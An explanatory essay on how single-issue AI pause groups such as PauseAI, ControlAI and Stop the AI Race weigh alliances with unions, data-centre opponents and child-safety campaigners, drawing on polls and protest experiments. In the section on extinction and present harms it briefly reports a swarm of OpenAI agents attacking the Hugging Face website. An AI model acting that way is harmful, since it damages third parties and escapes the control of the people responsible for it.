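# How single-issue AI safety groups work with allies whose wider politics differ

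## The groups, their demands and their possible allies

Single-issue AI safety groups campaign for one policy on artificial intelligence, their core ask, and take no position on other political questions. The core ask is usually a pause, meaning a halt to training AI systems more capable than today's, or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The people in these groups worry mainly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. None of the groups is big enough to win alone, and the trade unionists, climate activists, parents and religious conservatives who might help them mostly became concerned about AI for other reasons.

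### From private persuasion to public campaigns

People feared catastrophic AI before these groups formed. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the subject in the early 2000s, and for about twenty years most people who shared his fears did technical research or tried to persuade officials and company staff in private. According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, this "inside game" had results. The Biden administration issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, the UK set up an institute to test advanced models, and safety advocates got testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act of 2024. But Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act.

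On the other side, a network of super PACs (US committees that may spend without limit on elections) called Leading the Future started work in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It aims to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose the others. This gave campaigners who could not match that sum a stronger reason to seek large numbers of supporters instead, as a few had begun to do two years earlier.

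### The groups and their core asks

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* describes a network of national organisations with a small global body to coordinate them. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is independent and runs its own campaigns.

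PauseAI's main demand is a halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). It wants every UN member state to sign a treaty requiring this, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. A system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's. Developers passed that threshold long ago, and PauseAI now calls for a pause on "frontier" AI, the most advanced systems of the day. The proposal doesn't cover narrow tools, such as software that reads medical scans for cancer, and PauseAI's supporters object when journalists call them anti-AI.

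ControlAI's main demand, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, is more permanent, and its methods are quieter. The group grew in 2023 out of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy. Its staff brief legislators and its supporters write to them, but it holds no demonstrations. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI says it will not back any policy that leaves the extinction risk unchanged, and gives a moratorium on data centres as an example. Several of the possible allies described below want such a moratorium.

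Stop AI is the most confrontational of the groups. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so after its leaders refused to let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag on social media, and it demands that nobody build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, police arrested three of its protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

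Michaël Trazzi built Stop the AI Race around a smaller request. In September 2025 he and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, asking Google to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. This kind of promise is called a conditional pause, in which a company agrees to stop developing more powerful models if every other major developer credibly does the same. Trazzi took a similar request to the AI companies' San Francisco offices on 21 March 2026, and about 200 people came. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, he said he had looked for a request that company leaders and employees could support, and had not tried for the biggest possible crowd. The demand had grown by 14 November, when about 150 people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence,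 according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, which drew on the news agency AFP.

The Future of Life Institute works on more than one issue, so it does not fit the definition of a single-issue group. However, PauseAI took its idea from the institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems. The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped to found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations whose work ranges from state legislation to markets and the design of AI systems.

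### Who might help, and what they want

Present-harms groups focus mainly on what AI does now, such as job losses, deepfakes, the copying of artists' work and energy use. One is Pull the Plug, which started in Britain in January 2026. The complaints in its form *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* include surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage, and the form invites marchers to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. In *About Us*, the group demands that the British government pay for citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear evidence and decide policy, and treat their decisions as binding. An assembly might vote for a pause or for a different policy.

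Some broader campaigns have also demanded a pause. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the EU, calls for a temporary pause, data protection, legal liability for AI companies and the development of AI as a common good.

Trade unions have the longest record of winning limits on AI, almost all of it in contracts. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors gained control over digital replicas of themselves, and studios lost the right to replace writers with generative AI. It is harder to say what unions want from governments. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on labour and technology, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, would probably have no clear answer. Unions and AI safety groups still have some common ground. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill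 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Opponents of data centres have been much better than anyone else at getting people to attend meetings. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a municipality of about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar project. The township passed a six-month moratorium and the developer withdrew. The news site Heatmap counted more than 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025. The supporter list of the countryside charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland has grown from 400 to 4,000. These campaigners object to water use, electricity bills and the loss of farmland, and many of them are satisfied once the developer withdraws. Developers sometimes try again elsewhere. One that gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, proposed a similar project a hundred miles north.

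Child-safety campaigners focus on chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves and tools that turn children's photographs into sexual abuse material. Their cause has support in both US parties, and some of their organisations have moved a long way towards the pause groups' position. In November 2026 the child-safety group Heat Initiative joined the consumer organisation Public Citizen and two others in asking a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* quotes the Heat Initiative's chief executive first on suicide and abuse images, then on systems that their makers may be unable to control.

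One of the other plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, comes from the American right. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan are trying to bring Republicans, parents and religious leaders into the campaign. They told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that they defended modest legislation and data-centre protests as a way to build a coalition that leads to regulation of superintelligence. Humans First is another conservative group in the field. Among elected Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made job losses and child safety his top concerns.

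Senator Bernie Sanders is the central figure on the left. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Sanders speaks of jobs, privacy and human survival together, and the bill offers something to most of the allies above, since it would give residents a pause in construction and the others leverage over Congress. It has next to no chance of passing while Republicans hold both Congress and the White House. ControlAI, for the reason already given, does not support such measures.

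### The quarrel over extinction and present harms

People who fear extinction from AI and people who fight its present harms have distrusted each other for years, partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving. The first camp's concern starts from the speed of progress, which many in the second think companies exaggerate to sell their products. In their view, warnings that AI might kill everyone help advertise it by implying that it is immensely powerful, and draw attention away from the people it is already hurting. Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

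The charge that alarm about AI is good for the industry's business has some merit, since Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have both warned of existential danger while building the technology. The charge fits the protest groups less well. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US argues that campaigners should not trust any of the leading companies, and that all of them are in the same dangerous race. The industry has also spent money on electing politicians who will not regulate it. That seems odd if alarm is good for business, although a company could want the alarm without the regulation.

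The distrust is mutual. Water use is the reason press reports most often give for local opposition to data centres, but many AI safety advocates think the problem is greatly exaggerated. Understanding AI agrees, arguing that factories, farms and leisure use far more water. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that in a broad alliance, people with a "really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding" would swamp the safety advocates. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab answered that technical people underestimate what the public can grasp, and that some are plainly rude about it.

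The groups focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophe were never quite separate, and the events of 2026 have mixed them further. Émile Torres, one of the best-known critics of the AI safety field, has publicly supported Stop AI. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pull the plug*, a Guardian report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, describes a 28-year-old bartender who joined Pull the Plug after that summer and gave both events as her reason. She joined a present-harms group because she was afraid of catastrophe. When Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out leaflets in Brixton, people stopped to talk to him about present harms instead, such as schoolchildren losing the ability to think and sloppy work at the office.

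### Public opinion and the size of the groups

In an AP-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. Few thought either party was better at handling the issue.

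A second poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in October 2026, asked people which consequences of AI they considered a high risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these results:

| Consequence of AI's growth | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
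| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People unable to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

A third of adults are concerned about extinction from AI, a large share for a view that was recently considered eccentric. Concern about jobs is about twice as common and is shared by a majority in each party, so campaigners who talk about jobs start with a larger audience. The same poll found that about two-thirds opposed building new data centres.

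Few of the people who want AI developed more carefully have acted on that view. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on AI risk, argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities already hold it but do not yet treat it as a top priority. The groups' membership figures are consistent with this. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, and its weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Pull the Plug has about 300 members. ControlAI reaches the most people, with a mailing list of more than 200,000 according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, though being on a mailing list requires little commitment.

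Protest crowds are small but growing. More than 300 people joined the London march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised together in February 2026. PauseAI UK's own march on 21 November drew "hundreds" by one count and about a thousand according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The groups are also short of money. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026), a former organiser making a case for donations, considers grassroots work perhaps the most underfunded part of AI safety.

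### What can happen to a demand in company

Every campaign has a frame, an account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. ControlAI sees the problem as a technology that would be lethal whoever built it, so its remedy has to bind companies and governments everywhere. Pull the Plug objects to a handful of American companies having too much power, and wants to let the public decide. People can march together under both frames, but reporters and politicians will usually remember only one message, so a small group's message may be lost.

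Dilution means that the audience still hears the core ask, but as one item among many. Suppose a pause group joins nine other organisations at a rally and each makes one demand, with the others including royalties for illustrators and a cap on data-centre water use. The evening news accurately lists all ten demands, with the pause sixth, and hardly any viewers remember the pause.

Distortion means that the audience mistakes a group's core ask for a different demand. For example, a group might send a speaker to a meeting against a data centre outside a small town. She calls for an international halt to training more powerful systems, but the local paper reports that her group wants the building moved to the next county. More coverage like this would spread the misunderstanding.

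News coverage can mildly distort a group's demands even when no ally is involved. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) covered the November march under a headline about regulation, although the article explains that PauseAI UK wants a halt, and some marchers chanted for regulation. The distortion was greater for the San Francisco protest of March 2026. Most of the people there feared that AI would take over the world, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an AI-generated picture, used in some of the coverage, that showed them behind a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

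## Deciding whether to join forces

The pause groups are too small to win alone, so they have an obvious reason to look for allies, but some people in AI safety think that would be a mistake. They fear that partners with other priorities will take over the campaign, or that the public will back it without knowing what it is for. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to people's worries about AI after they join a campaign, which researchers have only partly measured.

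### What allies could add

In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes made PauseAI's case for a mass movement in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the essay asks for donations, so it may overstate the case.

The essay begins with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on extinction risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. To act, she would have to fight an industry that her own government is courting, and none of her voters has raised the subject. Something close to this happened at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. If that is typical, better briefings won't change much until politicians can see how many voters care. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the sociologist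 Charles Tilly, who thought a movement impresses politicians by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

PauseAI will struggle to mobilise enough people by itself. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and its strongest chapter, in France, has just over a hundred paying members. A large trade union already has members in most constituencies, as well as paid organisers, lawyers and a press office.

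A union's members also trust one another, which helps with recruitment. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before. Da Rui and Fournes use this finding to argue for training local organisers, but it supports alliances equally well, because a nurse is more likely to come to a meeting about AI if a colleague asks her than if a stranger hands her a leaflet.

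Many people are uneasy enough about AI that it is worth asking for their support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation now. In a Gallup poll of October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. People who want a regulator may not want a treaty, though, and in 2025 few people ranked AI among their main worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. An ally whose members already worry a lot about unemployment could bring some of that urgency to AI.

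Holly Elmore has built PauseAI US on this reasoning. She describes it as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training, whatever their reasons. Its community includes artists, actors who want control of their digital likeness, climate activists, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Elmore mainly fears extinction, but she argues that a pause would help with all of these problems, so members don't need to agree on which is worst. Her colleague Felix de Simone told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions.

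Critics reply that a halt to training bigger models does very little for some of these people. An image generator that already copies an illustrator's style would still copy it after the treaty came into force. Elmore's argument holds better for harms that grow as models improve, such as job losses and convincing deepfakes. The illustrator might still support a pause to stop things getting worse, or might decide a copyright lawsuit was a better use of her time.

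### From jobs to extinction

Many supporters of alliances expect people who arrive with everyday worries to become concerned about extinction later. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for Humans First, told Transformer that job losses, surveillance and data centres are "symptoms". He sees the underlying problem as a group of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account, and thinks campaigners against extinction are fighting the same problem from another angle. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and whose greatest fear is extinction, talks of taking "side roads" to the destination. PauseAI is trying this approach with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with employment and then moves on to the risk of catastrophe.

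On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to test which messages would make a good start. They used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best overall, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Even among 18 to 24-year-olds, it only reached fourth out of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal in general but did better with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which may interest a group hoping to reach conservatives.

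Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A counterexample is the 1983 film *The Day After*, which stirred up opposition to nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that the audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

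The test used a forced choice, which can only rank messages against each other, so the message that came last may still persuade people. Nobody had to sign or attend anything, either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The test also took place before the events of 2026. PauseAI's best week for volunteer sign-ups coincided with Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, which suggests that extinction warnings can recruit people when the subject is in the news, though perhaps mostly people who were already partly convinced.

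It is harder to find evidence that people who join because of jobs later start to want a pause. PauseAI's jobs campaign in France produced a survey that Le Monde reported, more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers, three simultaneous demonstrations and six partner organisations. That is a lot for a small chapter, but it doesn't show what the participants now think about superintelligence. Da Rui and Fournes also report that people who joined the London march of February 2026 over present harms came round to a pause, unprompted, at the assembly that closed it. But these people had given up part of their day to discuss AI with PauseAI's supporters, which most union members will never do.

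A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. This supports Sherman's case, because it means other concerns do bring people in. But if those members never change their minds, the group will slowly fill with people who want something else. PauseAI could fairly easily check whether their views change by asking new members what they want and asking them again six months later.

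### Capture by more popular causes

In September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would do more harm than good. Like McCoy, he thinks arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw large street protests, so organisers will have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. McCoy sees these fears as a way to bring people into the movement, but Leicht expects them to displace the organisers' original cause because they are more attractive politically.

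Leicht thinks AI safety is unusually bad at resisting this. People join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and they treat a change of demand as a betrayal. But useful AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10^25 training operations, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to road deaths. AI safety leaders who want to change course have no such figure to show their members, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling from year to year.

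He adds that a confused movement makes it easier for politicians to get away with doing little. A senator who hears that people want AI regulation can pass a weak law and claim to have delivered it. Advocates of a stricter law then find it hard to argue that voters would reward something different.

The meaning of PauseAI's word "frontier" changes with the technology, so its demand doesn't have to. A treaty to stop the most powerful systems is also a very simple demand. Leicht himself cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as a case where a single policy held very different people together. He wrote that AI safety had no goal on that scale, which was a fair description of a field asking for transparency rules and whistleblower protection, but doesn't describe PauseAI or ControlAI.

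PauseAI is less convincing on capture. Da Rui and Fournes list it among the ways their movement could fail and describe their safeguards. Every national chapter has to accept a charter and a code of conduct and refer important press requests to the central organisation, which can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. These rules bind PauseAI's own chapters, but not a trade union that marches beside them. If the union has fifty times as many members, it will probably write most of the joint press release.

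McCoy's reply, given to Transformer, is that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and whichever organised groups take part will shape the law. If safety groups stay away, the popular causes will still be in charge, and nobody involved will mention extinction. This seems right where the public is already angry, as it is about data centres. The argument is weaker where a movement would create the anger, and the public was less angry when Leicht wrote.

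Leicht has two further objections, both about reputation. In 2025, 99 senators voted against pre-emption, a proposed federal law to stop the states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. He believes they did so because they thought the public opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising that opposition, he argues, the industry could have dismissed it as "astroturf", a paid campaign posing as a popular one. He also fears that the public will blame respectable policy organisations for whatever the protesters do.

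The charge of astroturfing is more dangerous to a new movement than to an alliance with old organisations, because nobody can plausibly claim that AI safety donors invented the actors' union. But those donors could pay for the union's campaign on AI, and a journalist might find the payment. It is unknown how much politicians would then discount the views of the union's members. The AI industry would find the accusation awkward to press because it spends money on elections itself.

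Leicht recommends narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency, rather than a movement. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against AI-generated child abuse images. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on work, and both could join safety advocates to support a particular bill. Such groups are hard to capture because each already has its own cause. But if every group keeps to its own cause, none of them asks for a pause. Leicht judges a strategy by whether it produces sensible policy as circumstances change. His advice is good for that purpose, but it would be less useful to a group whose only aim is a treaty.

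### Support without understanding

Another objection comes from people who want radical measures and doubt that a crowd can deliver them. When PauseAI UK announced its joint march for February 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that only drastic measures would really help, such as an agreement with China to pause, or a ban on private individuals owning more than eight advanced AI chips. The commenter thought that no government would adopt such measures unless the people involved had a roughly accurate picture of what AI companies are trying to build, and that hardly anyone had one. Even employees of those companies, the commenter said, tend to imagine superintelligence as a better chatbot rather than something that can automate science and outmanoeuvre its opponents. The commenter concluded that campaigners should spend their time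 explaining what the companies are trying to build, and that talk of present harms gets in the way.

The commenter would have felt differently if a good policy were already feasible and lacked only supporters. Da Rui and Fournes think politics is closer to this situation than the objection assumes. In their division of labour, organisations such as ControlAI explain superintelligence to legislators, and the public shows that voters care. A legislator who gets 500 letters about AI notices that many people took the trouble to write, and may remember it at the next election, but she doesn't check the letters for technical accuracy.

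That works until somebody proposes a compromise. Suppose most of the 500 wrote because they were afraid for their jobs. The government offers a retraining scheme, which is far easier to deliver than a treaty, and 400 of them are satisfied. The legislator who understood her briefing now has 100 voters behind her. A pause will survive this kind of bargaining only if enough supporters know why a retraining scheme is not a substitute. The number needed probably varies by country, and nobody has an estimate.

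The public may also understand more than the commenter assumed. A third of American adults told pollsters that extinction was a high risk. They may have been picturing superintelligence or a film about robots, but campaigners can build on their concern.

### Conflationary alliances

Several people on LessWrong worry that a broad front against AI would be a conflationary alliance, one whose members unite around a word they understand differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). During his PhD, Critch interviewed people about what they meant by "consciousness" and found that they applied the word to whatever inner experience they valued. They could form a broad alliance around the moral importance of consciousness without noticing that they were talking about different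 things.

"AI safety" can easily work in the same way. To a parent it may mean a chatbot that won't discuss suicide with a fourteen-year-old, and to ControlAI it means that nobody builds superintelligence. "Pause" is ambiguous too, though it sounds more precise. A farmer might take it to mean a pause in building data centres, and a teacher a pause in putting chatbots into classrooms. All of them could sign the same open letter. The trouble would come when a legislator offered one of them what he wanted and he stopped campaigning with the others.

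The members of Elmore's coalition want a pause for different reasons, but if they all take "pause" to mean a halt to frontier training, those differences are harmless and the coalition is not conflationary. Similarly, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate organisations disagree about a great deal but hold together because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. She was unsure whether AI's various critics could ever agree on one goal, and suggested that they meet regularly to look for one.

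A conflationary alliance, whose members use the same words to mean different things, can still be useful for blocking a policy. Opponents of federal pre-emption of state AI laws in 2025 needed to agree only that states should keep their powers, not on how states should use them. A treaty requires agreement on a text, and a conflationary alliance will probably break up over the drafting. A pause group can ask each prospective partner what result would make it stop campaigning. If the answer is a cancelled building project or a better contract, the alliance should last about as long as that dispute.

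### Experiments on messages and protests

Many critics claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. If it does, present-harms groups have a good reason to refuse an alliance with a pause group. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the first half of 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

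The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. The second read five about immediate risks, the third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the scale.

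| What participants rated | Study 1: 3,000 in the US | Study 2: 3,000 in the US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

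The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it.

One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference just missed statistical significance after the correction. The third and largest study found no such effect, so the result may have been due to chance. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

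*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the finding to support a general rule that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. That goes further than the data, since Hoes and Gilardi measured only what people thought after reading a few headlines once. Talk of extinction could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms even if the public still cares about both, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes. A present-harms group that competes with safety organisations for grants might not find the experiment reassuring. A pause group has the opposite fear, that talk of present harms will crowd out extinction when the two share a platform.

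*The Persuasive Power of Protest. How Protest wins Public Support* (Wouters, 2019) tested how protesters' traits affect public support, adding diversity to Tilly's list. Wouters showed people television news items about a demonstration, which he had altered so that the protesters seemed more or less diverse, well behaved, united and so on. He then repeated the experiment in the United States with a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality. In both experiments, viewers gave more support to protesters who were diverse, behaved worthily and acted in unison. The American experiment suggested that this was partly because viewers identified more with such protesters. Viewers' existing beliefs also strongly affected how they judged the demonstrators.

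Allies can make a protest more diverse, but they may also make it look less united if they bring their own banners and chants. Transformer described the crowd at the San Francisco protest of March 2026 as mostly male and nearly all white, so almost any ally would have made it more diverse. Wouters's results suggest that a march works better when its participants are diverse but act in unison, which is easier if the organisers agree on a single message beforehand.

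Unity may matter to politicians as well. *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes* (2022) notes that people at the same demonstration often want different things. It hypothesizes that crowds with similar demands win more concessions, because decision-makers find one message easier to understand and so more persuasive. Bystanders also seem to judge movements by Tilly's four qualities. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* tested this in three online experiments on how people judge a movement before deciding whether to take part. It found broad support for the idea, and people who rated a movement highly on the four qualities also tended to see it as legitimate and effective.

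None of these experiments tested what an audience thinks a pause group wants after seeing it share a platform with a present-harms group. They also didn't follow people for long enough to show whether someone who joined over jobs came to support a treaty. A researcher could test the first question in a few weeks with Wouters's method, by showing viewers the same march with and without the partner's banners.

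### An illustration: reach and share

Such an experiment would measure the share of an audience that hears the core ask. A pause group could use that figure to judge whether a joint event is worth holding. For a joint event and a solo event, the group would multiply the number of people reached by the share who hear the ask, then compare the two results to see which event gets the ask to more people.

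Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause group marches alone and 100,000 people see some coverage of the march. Since the pause is the only demand, 60% of them take it in. With partners, the group could reach 400,000 people.

| Event | People reached | Share who hear the ask | People who hear the ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo march | 100,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
| Joint march, pause prominent | 400,000 | 25% | 100,000 |
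| Joint march, break-even | 400,000 | 15% | 60,000 |
| Joint march, pause buried | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 |

If a joint march reaches four times as many people as the group would alone, the share who hear the group's message can fall from 60% to 15% before fewer people hear it overall. With ten times the reach, the share could fall to 6%. A very small group can therefore accept a lot of dilution, because few people hear it when it marches alone. A group that already gets wide news coverage by itself has less to gain.

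The sum counts everyone who misses the ask as zero, but people who come away with a distorted version of it should count against the group. In the second row, another 20% of the audience, or 80,000 people, might come away believing that the group wants data centres moved somewhere else. If correcting one of them takes as much effort as informing one new person, the joint march's net gain is 20,000, compared with 60,000 for the solo march.

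Who is listening also matters. The solo march may mostly reach people who follow AI news and have often heard about the pause, while a union's newsletter reaches people who haven't. In that case, a raw count of listeners undervalues the joint event. But 20 legislators may matter more than 20,000 members of the public, and they may listen more closely to a small delegation with one request than to a large crowd with ten. A joint march can also take months of meetings between organisers, who might have spent that time recruiting.

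The sum also covers only a single day, while an association with a partner can last for years. If the partner later endorses a party, or one of its officials says something vile, journalists can look up who marched with it, and the pause group will have to answer for the connection to people who never saw the march. An association can also help a small group for years. A politician who knows PauseAI only as the people who marched with the nurses may agree to a meeting she would have refused to strangers with a theory about superintelligence.

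## Choosing a demand that allies can share

A pause group and its partners have to decide what to ask for. They can put everyone's demands into one long list, as the Pro-Human Declaration does, or march together with separate demands, as PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug did in London in February 2026. A single demand is easier for the public to remember, and campaigners have found such demands in several ways. Stop the AI Race asks company heads for a promise modest enough for their own employees to support. The left and right in the United States worked together to block a law that both disliked. Bernie Sanders proposed halting data-centre construction, a demand that residents, unions and safety groups could each use for their own purposes.

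### A conditional promise from company heads

Stop the AI Race wants the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to a conditional pause. No company has to stop until the others do, so making the promise shouldn't put any company behind its rivals. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s similarly called for both superpowers to halt at once.

The companies have already made statements close to this demand. On the web page for its second march, Stop The AI Race (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said at the Davos conference in January 2026 that he was open to a conditional pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing if another developer is closer to AGI. Stop The AI Race also complains that in February Anthropic dropped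 an older promise to pause if its own AI became too dangerous.

Trazzi's hunger strike outside Google DeepMind lasted two and a half weeks and ended for health reasons before Google had agreed to anything. He still considers it a success because four months later a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part, and Hassabis said "I think so". The strike may have prompted the question, but the journalist might have asked it anyway.

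Trazzi told Understanding AI that support from Google employees had been crucial to the strike, and he hoped for similar support from Anthropic employees. He aimed the march of 21 March 2026 at people who had joined the company believing that it would develop AI responsibly, so he passed over demands that might have drawn the largest crowd. An Anthropic researcher can call for a conditional pause without asking her employer to fall behind OpenAI, but she would find it harder to join a march to close the company down.

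About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier AI safety protests in the United States, although *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported only "dozens". Understanding AI argues that the demand attracted more people because it left out the difficult details. Marchers didn't have to agree on which companies count as major, what they would stop doing, for how long, or how anyone would check. Several speakers talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, which the demand doesn't mention.

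The second march, on Saturday 11 July, was larger. Crowd estimates ranged from over 200 (the San Francisco Chronicle, cited in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*) to about 350 (the German news site rf-news' *San Francisco*) and about 400 (Financial Express, 2026). This time Stop the AI Race had partners, including PauseAI, Stop AI, QuitGPT, AI Action and Evitable, and the event had a broader name, "The AI Protest". QuitGPT had earlier protested at OpenAI's headquarters over a new contract. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a woman at that protest who worked for a climate organisation and was worried about how much water and electricity data centres use.

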